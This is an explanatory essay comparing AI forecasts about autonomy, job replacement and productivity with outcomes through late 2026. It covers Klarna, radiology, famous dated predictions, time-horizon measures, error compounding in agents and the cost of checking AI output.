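# Promised and realised AI: the gap in autonomy, job replacement and productivity

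## Three kinds of promise and how to tell whether they were kept

The gap between promised and realised artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between what people forecast the technology would do by a certain time and what it does in use. Engineers, executives, investors and economists have made such forecasts since the 1950s. Most predict that machines will work without supervision, take over people's jobs, or raise an economy's output per hour of work. Some forecasts came true on time or early, others failed, and many were too vague to judge.

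In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its customer service assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. That December, Fortune (2024) reported that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski had presented the company's results through an AI-generated version of himself, to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. The financial technology site Finextra reported that Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company did not replace people who left, and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000. In 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski told an interviewer that the company had given cost too much weight in organising the work, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (quoted in Gizmodo).

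Klarna did not clearly break its promise, because the figure of 700 described an amount of work and the company never said it had dismissed 700 people. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the total. It stayed in use, and by early 2026 Klarna put its work at that of more than 850 full-time staff, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The assistant deals with most customers' questions and Klarna employs fewer people than it did, though it took automation further than its customers would accept. These figures don't show whether Klarna gets more out of each hour of work, because a count of conversations doesn't measure whether customers' problems were solved.

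### Running alone, replacing workers, raising output

The promise of machines that run by themselves now mostly concerns AI agents. These are systems that use an AI model and tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out a task in several steps. An agent's autonomy is how much of the task it completes without a person guiding, approving or correcting its work.

Developers can partly choose how autonomous an agent is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They imagine an agent whose model, tools and request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay fixed, and vary only the user's role. An operator plans and runs the research while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A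 consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which comes back for preferences and corrections. Approvers and observers do even less. On this scale, a simple agent that does sums all day in the background has much more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every step.

A developer can therefore raise an agent's designed autonomy in an afternoon by removing the button that asks for approval. That change doesn't ensure that the work still comes out right, and someone other than the user may be making sure that it does. Supervision means all the human work that keeps a deployed system acceptable: monitoring, approving, checking, correcting and rescuing. For example, staff in an operations centre may do a lot of this work for a driverless car, while its passenger does none.

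Whether the promise about jobs was kept depends on whether AI substitutes for workers or assists them. Labour substitution means that AI does work employers used to pay people to do, so they employ or hire fewer people for it. With assistance, the same people stay and do the work faster or better. Assistance can also lead to substitution. If AI helps every member of a team work twice as fast and the team has no more work than before, the manager may not fill the next vacancy. Economists also measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. Exposure does not measure job losses, because an occupation in which AI could do seven tasks out of ten has the same exposure whether employers cut every post or none.

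For the promise about output, the basic quantity is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It can rise simply because workers get more equipment. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and economists calculate it as a remainder:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

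Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. Labour productivity then rises by about 2%. Total factor productivity rises by 3 − 1.33 − 0.67, or 1%, and the extra equipment accounts for the rest of the rise in labour productivity. The distinction matters for AI because a country that builds many data centres is adding expensive capital, which may by itself raise output per hour.

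A technology can fulfil some of the three promises without fulfilling the others. Spreadsheets raised output per hour but still needed somebody at the keyboard the whole time. A fully autonomous machine that costs more to run than the worker it replaced leaves its owner worse off.

### From ability to value

Several steps separate a capable model from a richer country. First, the model does a task in a test. A developer then builds a product that does the task reliably on real material. A firm adopts the product and reorganises its work around it. The firm's costs fall or its output rises and, if enough firms achieve the same, national economic figures change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide a similar path into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: models, products, users learning what to do with them,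 and the slower changes in organisations and law.

An invented example shows how one step can succeed and the next fail. A wholesaler receives 960 supplier invoices a day. Ten clerks share the work of comparing each invoice with the order and the delivery note. Each comparison takes five minutes, so the work fills their combined 80 working hours a day.

In a test, a model matches 97 out of 100 invoices correctly. On a wholesaler's own paperwork, which includes photographs of crumpled paper and bills for partial deliveries, it matches 85 out of 100 and doesn't flag the 15 it got wrong. The clerks have to recheck every invoice, so the product is no use to them even though the model's ability is real.

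The firm buys a better product that flags its doubtful cases. But the clerks are personally responsible for wrong payments, so they use it only for invoices in foreign languages. A survey would now count the firm as using AI, although the working day is much the same as before.

If the clerks instead use the AI on every invoice and need two minutes rather than five, that frees 48 of the 80 hours. The firm saves no money, because it still employs ten clerks and still pays its suppliers in one batch on Fridays. The clerks spend the spare hours on other things, some of them useful.

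Next the firm reorganises. It leaves six posts empty as people depart, and four clerks do the matching in 32 hours. The firm saves six salaries but pays for licences, a full-time technician who keeps the software connected to the accounts, and occasional duplicate payments. It has replaced workers either way, but it loses money if these cost as much as seven salaries and gains if they cost as much as two. Invoices per hour rise from 12 to 30, or to 24 if the technician's eight hours are counted.

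Even then, national productivity may not rise. Invoice matching is a small part of the economy, the former clerks may move to less productive jobs, and suppliers may use their own AI to dispute more payments. Narayanan and Kapoor think arms races like this last one already absorb gains in legal services and scientific research.

Research on firms also finds that much of the trouble arises after they buy AI. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a study of AI in companies, draws on Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which most failures happen after an organisation has decided to adopt a technology, while it is putting it into practice. The paper argues that because competitors can all buy much the same models, differences in results must come from differences in what firms can do with them. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines companies' use of ChatGPT, warns against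 assuming that rapid adoption immediately changes productivity.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives three reasons why the later steps may not stay slow: ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, competition pushes firms and governments to adopt AI, and machines that do part of the thinking could speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is too short for the hard parts to begin. By their account, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later, and nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. They grant that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

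The disagreement is about whether better AI can remove the later obstacles. A sufficiently able system might well redesign the wholesaler's payment routine, but it is harder to see how it would change who is liable for a wrong payment. National figures can't settle this yet because, as the same review points out, two explanations fit the missing gains equally well. Integration may really be slow, or the economy may be early in a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity lags while firms invest in reorganising and rises afterwards.

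### What makes a promise checkable

A promise that anyone can check specifies a date, a measurable outcome, a scope and a probability. Siemiatkowski's remark that AI could ultimately replace all jobs has no date, so it can never be proved wrong. His hope for a staff of 2,000 is easier to check because anyone can count employees, but it is much harder to establish how many of the departures were due to AI.

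OpenAI made a more careful promise in autumn 2025, when it set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that "can carry out" clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that the company reached the goal on time, by its own measurements. The promise had a date and a scope but no success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. "Can carry out" could mean that the system sometimes succeeds, in which case OpenAI kept its promise, or that a researcher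 can hand over a task and rely on the system to finish it, in which case the company has not yet kept it.

Forecasters omit probability more often than any other element. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance is not refuted when it fails to happen, since that should occur three times in ten. Only a run of forecasts shows whether the stated chances were sound. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a failed forecast scores 0.81 at 90% confidence but 0.36 at 60%.

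A missed date also differs from a false claim, though people often call both hype. If a founder says in January that a product will work by December and it doesn't, the poor forecast is evidence about the founder's judgement. Claiming that the product works today, while staff secretly do the job by hand, is untrue and so is evidence about the founder's honesty.

A missed deadline shows at most that a promise was not kept by that date, not that it never will be. If people step in less often than last year and the system copes with longer tasks, that would suggest the gap is shrinking. It also helps to compare the result with the original scope of the promise, because a service that works in one city with staff on call may be a fine achievement and still not be what its makers promised.

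### How able the systems are in late 2026

AI systems in late 2026 are very capable, though it is easy to mistake a shortfall in jobs replaced or output gained for a lack of ability. The usual measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, popularised the measure and updated it in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

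The human times for the new tasks behind that figure are mostly estimates. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 earlier tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Progress is fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who judged none of the results useful. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was borderline, whereas every model had clearly fallen short a year earlier.

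Work inside the AI companies falls somewhere between these results. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's claim that its agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers put in. Yet without help, its agents fail to finish more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. The author and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from test scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, since he had to convert one index of ability into another to get them. But it is plausible that test scores overstate the horizons, because test designers favour tasks with clear right answers, and employers mostly can't limit work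 to such tasks.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers the whole path from a model's ability to national output. Comparing old predictions with what happened shows how well people forecast and in which direction they err. But this evidence has a selection effect: people remember spectacular forecasts and forget dull ones, so the predictions available to study differ from those left out. Economic theory can show what must be true before a capable system displaces a worker, but it can't show how often those conditions hold.

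Experiments come closest to proving that a tool caused a change. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people use the tool, or which tasks they use it for, so they can attribute the difference in results to the tool, at least for those people, tasks and model version. Tests in which AI does paid work alone measure its ability and reliability, but not its adoption. Somebody has to observe a system in use, such as driving a taxi or answering a company's email, to find out how much supervision it needs and what that costs. Operators don't always publish what they observe.

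Company surveys reach thousands of firms, but they record what managers believe, which may differ from what happened. Their definitions also vary. In one survey, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, while official European and OECD figures were far lower. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) attributes the gap to different populations and definitions. National productivity statistics cover the whole economy, so researchers can rarely use them to isolate the effect of AI. Employment records can reveal which workers lost jobs and which were never hired, though interest rates or a slump in one industry can produce similar patterns. Estimates of when lasting gains will arrive rely on many of these findings, so an error in one can shift the estimated date by years.

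## The record of dated predictions about AI

Famous predictions about AI usually include a date, but seldom a definition of success and almost never a probability. The table below lists five of the best known. Well-known forecasts aren't a fair sample, so these are more useful for seeing how forecasts go wrong than for estimating how often.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made the oldest of these predictions in 1965. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes it, and the online catalogue AGIRecord traces it to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made his at a conference in 2016, and the podcast Data Skeptic quotes it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published his on his blog, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made his forecast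 about code at a live event, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). His forecast about jobs comes from an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which paraphrases his figures rather than quoting them.

| Forecaster and date | Wording | Deadline | Left unsaid | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines would be up to "doing any work that a man can do" | 1985 | Probability | Failed |
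| Hinton, 2016 | "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though it might take ten | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Which of a radiologist's tasks; probability | Right about some narrow image-reading tasks, wrong about the job |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025, with a material effect on what companies produce | End of 2025 | How many companies; how large a change; probability | True of some programming teams, not of companies in general |
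| Amodei, March 2025 | "I think we'll be there in three to six months", with AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Whose code; how to count it; probability | Missed; Anthropic itself probably got there by January 2026 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Probability | Still open |

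Simon had made premature predictions before. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes, he said that machines that think, learn and create already existed and would in a "visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The two men also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that one reason for such optimism was that some researchers expected to discover fairly easily how the human mind works, and so learn what to build.

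Altman's prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong, since a handful of agents at one company would satisfy it. Programmers were using more than a handful. In January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny wrote that AI had produced all of his code for over two months, and that he had submitted 22 sets of changes in one day and 27 the day before, according to Fortune (2026). But Altman's colleague Kevin Weil had also promised agents that would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. A year later, the writer Cal Newport treated it as clear in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this hadn't happened. He was probably right about most offices, even though Altman's prediction came true for some programmers.

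Amodei's forecast about code is easier to score because it had a number and a short deadline. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, checked it just over seven months later and charitably read it as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the lines that Anthropic added to its shared code, and 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every throwaway script would bring the share closer to 90%. Amodei had meanwhile told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and then, when pressed, that it held "on many teams".

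By January 2026 Cherny put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". If he was right, the forecast came true there after about ten months instead of six. Fortune (2026) reported that month that AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code in most other businesses. Redwood Research treats "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42 (lower is better). A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04. The share of code is a weak guide to output, because engineers use AI to produce a lot of code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Redwood guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

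Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs can't be scored before 2030. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, but by May *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as changing his account. In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). One of Amodei's less famous forecasts is better made. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a remote worker can do on a computer. He put his confidence at 70% or 80%, and the forecast can be scored in 2029.

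### The radiologists

Ten years of data now exist on what happened after Hinton's remark about radiologists. He compared them to the cartoon coyote who has already run off the cliff, and said people should stop training them. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls finding the argument compelling and hearing no objection from either of the AI pioneers on stage with Hinton. Gans separates the prediction that software would take over image-based diagnosis from the advice to stop training doctors. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers and how radiologists spend their day, about which he had no special knowledge.

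He was soon proved partly right about AI's ability. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to the researcher Deena Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Many commercial products followed. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Of these, 1,094 were for radiology, and the FDA authorised all but 15 of those after the start of 2016.

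The count of FDA-cleared AI tools includes new versions of old products, and hospitals do not have to buy cleared tools. About 30% of US radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025, according to Issue Number One (2026), while estimates of how many use it at all are closer to half. Evidence that the tools help patients is even more limited. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported that only 0.3% of the cleared radiology tools had a registered trial.

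Meanwhile, the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology, from 30,723 to 36,024 in the Medicare data reported by Imaging Technology News (2024). Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026) uses a different count, which rose by about 12% from 2010 to 2022, barely faster than the population. Average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, which Mousa puts at over 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third in that time, so the real gain was much smaller.

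Hospitals also kept training radiologists. They offered 1,297 training posts in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2022 and 1,477 in 2026, based on adding up the figures in AuntMinnie (2026). They filled all but one in 2022 and about 98% in 2026. There were fewer applicants in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Worry about AI may have contributed, but a single year's dip could have many causes.

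Mousa gives several reasons why capable software didn't replace radiologists. Most models look for one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total but address a minority of scans. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital whose data the developers didn't use. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

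Radiologists had already used software that did well in trials but brought little benefit in practice. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which doctors did better with it than without. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening in which they used it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of US mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

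In a 2004 experiment, breast-screening specialists who saw prompts from detection software found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, and many doctors seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear.

Law and insurance also keep a doctor involved. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few products allowed to work alone. It must reject poor photographs and refer those patients to a specialist, and its maker compensates clinics for the software's errors.

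In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The share may be higher now, since many radiologists work remotely and do little except read scans.

Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General read 27% more plain X-rays and 98% more CT scans within a year. American doctors responded to quicker results by ordering more, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. An ageing population and doctors' fear of lawsuits have added to demand since then.

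The growth of the profession therefore doesn't prove that AI saved no labour, because hospitals might have needed even more radiologists without it. AI may also have saved very little so far. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and considers himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that he has to "make more decisions every single day because of the AI", since checking what the tools produce adds work.

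Gans regards radiology as an informative case for other jobs because it looked like an easy target and survived. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* replies that US law and insurance protect radiologists in ways that few other workers enjoy, and that Hinton's comment was offhand rather than a considered forecast. Some hospital managers agree that the barrier is mostly legal. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports and disputes. The case is probably a good guide to work where mistakes are dangerous and somebody must be liable for them, but it is a much poorer guide to programming or translation, where an employer can switch to software without asking anyone. According to Mousa, machines already make 94% of content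 moderation decisions on Facebook.

Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports him saying that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* he says he was off by about a factor of three, which would extend his forecast from five years to fifteen, ending in 2031.

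### Do abilities come early and uses late?

The radiology case fits a popular theory that people expect new AI abilities too late and their widespread use too early. Studies of larger sets of forecasts support only part of this theory. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), collected 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. Many put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Simon's forecast of twenty years falls in the middle of that range. Forecasts that stay the same distance ahead as the years pass are probably based on little evidence about machines.

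More recent forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

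Some forecasts of AI ability have overestimated the pace of progress. Simon and Newell's were decades too early. The heads of AI companies seem to have been about right on ability lately, or slightly too early. OpenAI reached its goal of an automated research intern on time, by its own measurements. Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that over three years the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted how it would develop in coding. This was his own assessment, but Fortune also judged him largely accurate about abilities and less so about their effects. The forecasts that underestimated the pace came mostly from people outside the companies, in the 2020s, and concerned tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics.

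The other half of the theory, that use comes later than forecast, has held up better, but some of the contrast comes from how people judge forecasts. A forecast of ability counts as correct the first time any system does the task, while a forecast of use counts as correct only once the use is common. AI was writing 90% of the code on some Anthropic teams by October 2025, perhaps across the company by January 2026, and less than half of it in most other businesses at that time. A forecast about AI's share of coding can therefore look nearly right or badly wrong, depending on which group the listener had in mind.

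### Why expectations run ahead

Company founders have financial reasons to name early dates. They need to raise enormous sums for computing, and investors pay more for returns that seem large and close. Existing shareholders also benefit when others believe the predictions. Redwood Research notes that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing fast.

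An incentive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast false. Amodei warned Axios about jobs after a day on stage promoting his company's products, and critics called such warnings hype. But in the same interview he suggested that the government could take perhaps 3% of the revenue whenever someone uses an AI model, and pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. He answered the critics by asking what would happen if the warnings were right.

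Honest observers overestimate AI too, because they infer too much from what they have seen. A demonstration shows that a system can do something under conditions its makers chose, but a product has to work for whoever uses it. People make a similar mistake with test scores. Even for humans, the link between a test and a job can be weak. Mousa cites a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms, in which accuracy on a standard set of images had essentially no relation to accuracy on real patients. There is little reason to trust such a test more for software, which may also fail in ways that no doctor would.

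Forecasts also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Amodei said that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, and that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) said that AI would be writing all code in a year, although the article below it kept both qualifications. VentureBeat quoted Altman's "may" correctly, but under a heading that said agents "will join the workforce this year".

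News reports sometimes change the subject or deadline of a forecast as well. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company would probably have an AI in 2025 that could act as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Axios summed this up as a prediction that mid-level coders would soon be unnecessary, which turned a forecast about ability into one about jobs. In January 2026 Fortune gave Amodei's forecast as six to nine months, when he had said three to six, which made him look more accurate than he had been. Amodei shares the blame with journalists, since he said "absolutely true" first and added the qualification afterwards.

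Many Americans believe the predictions that AI will eliminate jobs but doubt the ones about its benefits. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Only 23% of the public thought that AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 73% of the experts. Pew asked these questions in 2024, before most people had heard of AI agents. A year later, 71% of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently.

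### Targets, late arrivals and warnings

Defenders of bold predictions say that the dates are goals meant to make engineers hurry, and that a technology can change the world even if it arrives late. This defence has some merit. Computers took forty years instead of the predicted ten to beat the world chess champion, and nobody now thinks that the attempt failed. AI's share of the code in ordinary businesses was far below 90% in early 2026, but three years earlier it had been close to zero. Redwood Research has criticised Amodei, but it wants company heads to make more short-term predictions and worries that harsh scoring will lead them to avoid specifics.

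The defence that a date can spur engineers works best when only the company relies on that date. Elon Musk's repeated dates for driverless taxis may have spurred his engineers, but customers and investors also made decisions based on them. The possible harm is clearer still with radiologists, because they take years to train and a missing class can't be replaced quickly. A doctor writing in The New Republic was at college when Hinton told people to stop training radiologists, and was in his second year of residency when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024. If hospitals had followed the advice, today's shortage of radiologists would be considerably worse.

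Warnings are harder to score than promises, because people who heed a warning may prevent the predicted outcome. Amodei told Axios that he was speaking out so that governments and companies would prepare, and that workers would be "a little bit better off" simply for having heard him. If retraining and new policies kept unemployment low until 2030, his forecast would look wrong, and it would be very hard to tell whether he had exaggerated the danger or his warning had worked.

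## Why a capable system may still not replace a worker

Law and insurance help explain why software didn't replace radiologists, but a capable system can fail to replace a worker even where no rule protects the job. Small errors add up over a long task, and somebody has to check the result. The worker usually has other duties the system can't take over, and the system may cost more than it saves. Simple arithmetic shows how large these obstacles are and what would remove them.

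### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and has the same chance p of success at each step, whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of success = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

The formula also shows why small improvements in accuracy matter. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show in a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

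The Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to time instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He found that METR's early results roughly fit a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, high reliability is possible only on very short tasks. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only about 14 minutes at 99%.

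Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The revised formula adds a number k, which describes how the failure rate changes. With t for the length of the task and h for the 50% horizon, it is:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

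This is the half-life model when k is 1, and the failure rate falls over time when k is below 1. Ord reports a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the agent's chance of completing both days' work rises from 25% to 35%, but its chance of completing short tasks falls. The table shows each version's predictions for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
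|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

METR's measurements fall between the two columns. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. The constant rate predicts about three times shorter, and the falling rate between six and seven. The figures for 99% are much less certain. Ord points out that another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the falling-rate formula does. The 14-minute figure therefore illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, but it is too uncertain to use in deciding what to delegate.

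The failure rate may not actually fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same pattern can arise from mixing easy and hard tasks, because the long tasks that succeed are mostly easy ones. To test whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks, Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The chance of success at each step therefore isn't fixed, although p^n assumes it is.

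Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and gave them every number and instruction they needed. Qwen3-32B nearly always got the first step right, yet its chance of an error-free total fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation, models made more mistakes later. Models that reason before answering didn't have this weakness, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

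The formula also counts a task as failed if the agent makes any mistake, but agents can often notice and repair a failed step. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right also repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR saw signs of this in early 2025, when newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat failed actions.

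*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used error correction to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in a version that takes more than a million moves. The system asked a model for one move at a time, counted each answer as a vote, and repeated the question until one answer led by a set number of votes. If the model is right 99% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate per move to about one in 970,000, and a lead of four to about one in 96 million.

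Voting works here because the puzzle divides into small steps that the researchers specified in advance, and because the right answer is the most likely one at each step. Paid work seldom meets both conditions. If a model misinterprets a customer's request, it may do so in the same way every time, and voting will then select the wrong answer.

### What checking costs

Unless an agent is almost perfect, somebody has to find out which of its results are good. The time and money a person spends on this is the verification cost. Let w be the cost of having a person do a task, c the cost of having AI do it, v the cost of checking the result and p the chance that the result is right. Assume for now that the check catches every error and that a person redoes each failed task from scratch. The firm always pays c and v, and it pays w again in the share of cases that fail. Using AI is cheaper when:

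c + v + (1 − p) × w < w

which simplifies to:

c + v < p × w

A product description and a legal memo might each cost $60 to write by hand and $2 to draft with AI. Checking the description costs $15, and 80% of drafts are good, so each draft costs $17 with checking and saves an average of $48 of writing by hand. Including the cost of rewriting failed drafts by hand, the average description costs $29. Checking the memo costs $40, because a lawyer has to look up the cases it cites, and only half of the drafts are good. Each draft then costs $42 with checking but saves an average of only $30, so the average memo costs $72, which is $12 more than without AI. A cheaper model wouldn't help, because checking alone costs more than the $30 saved.

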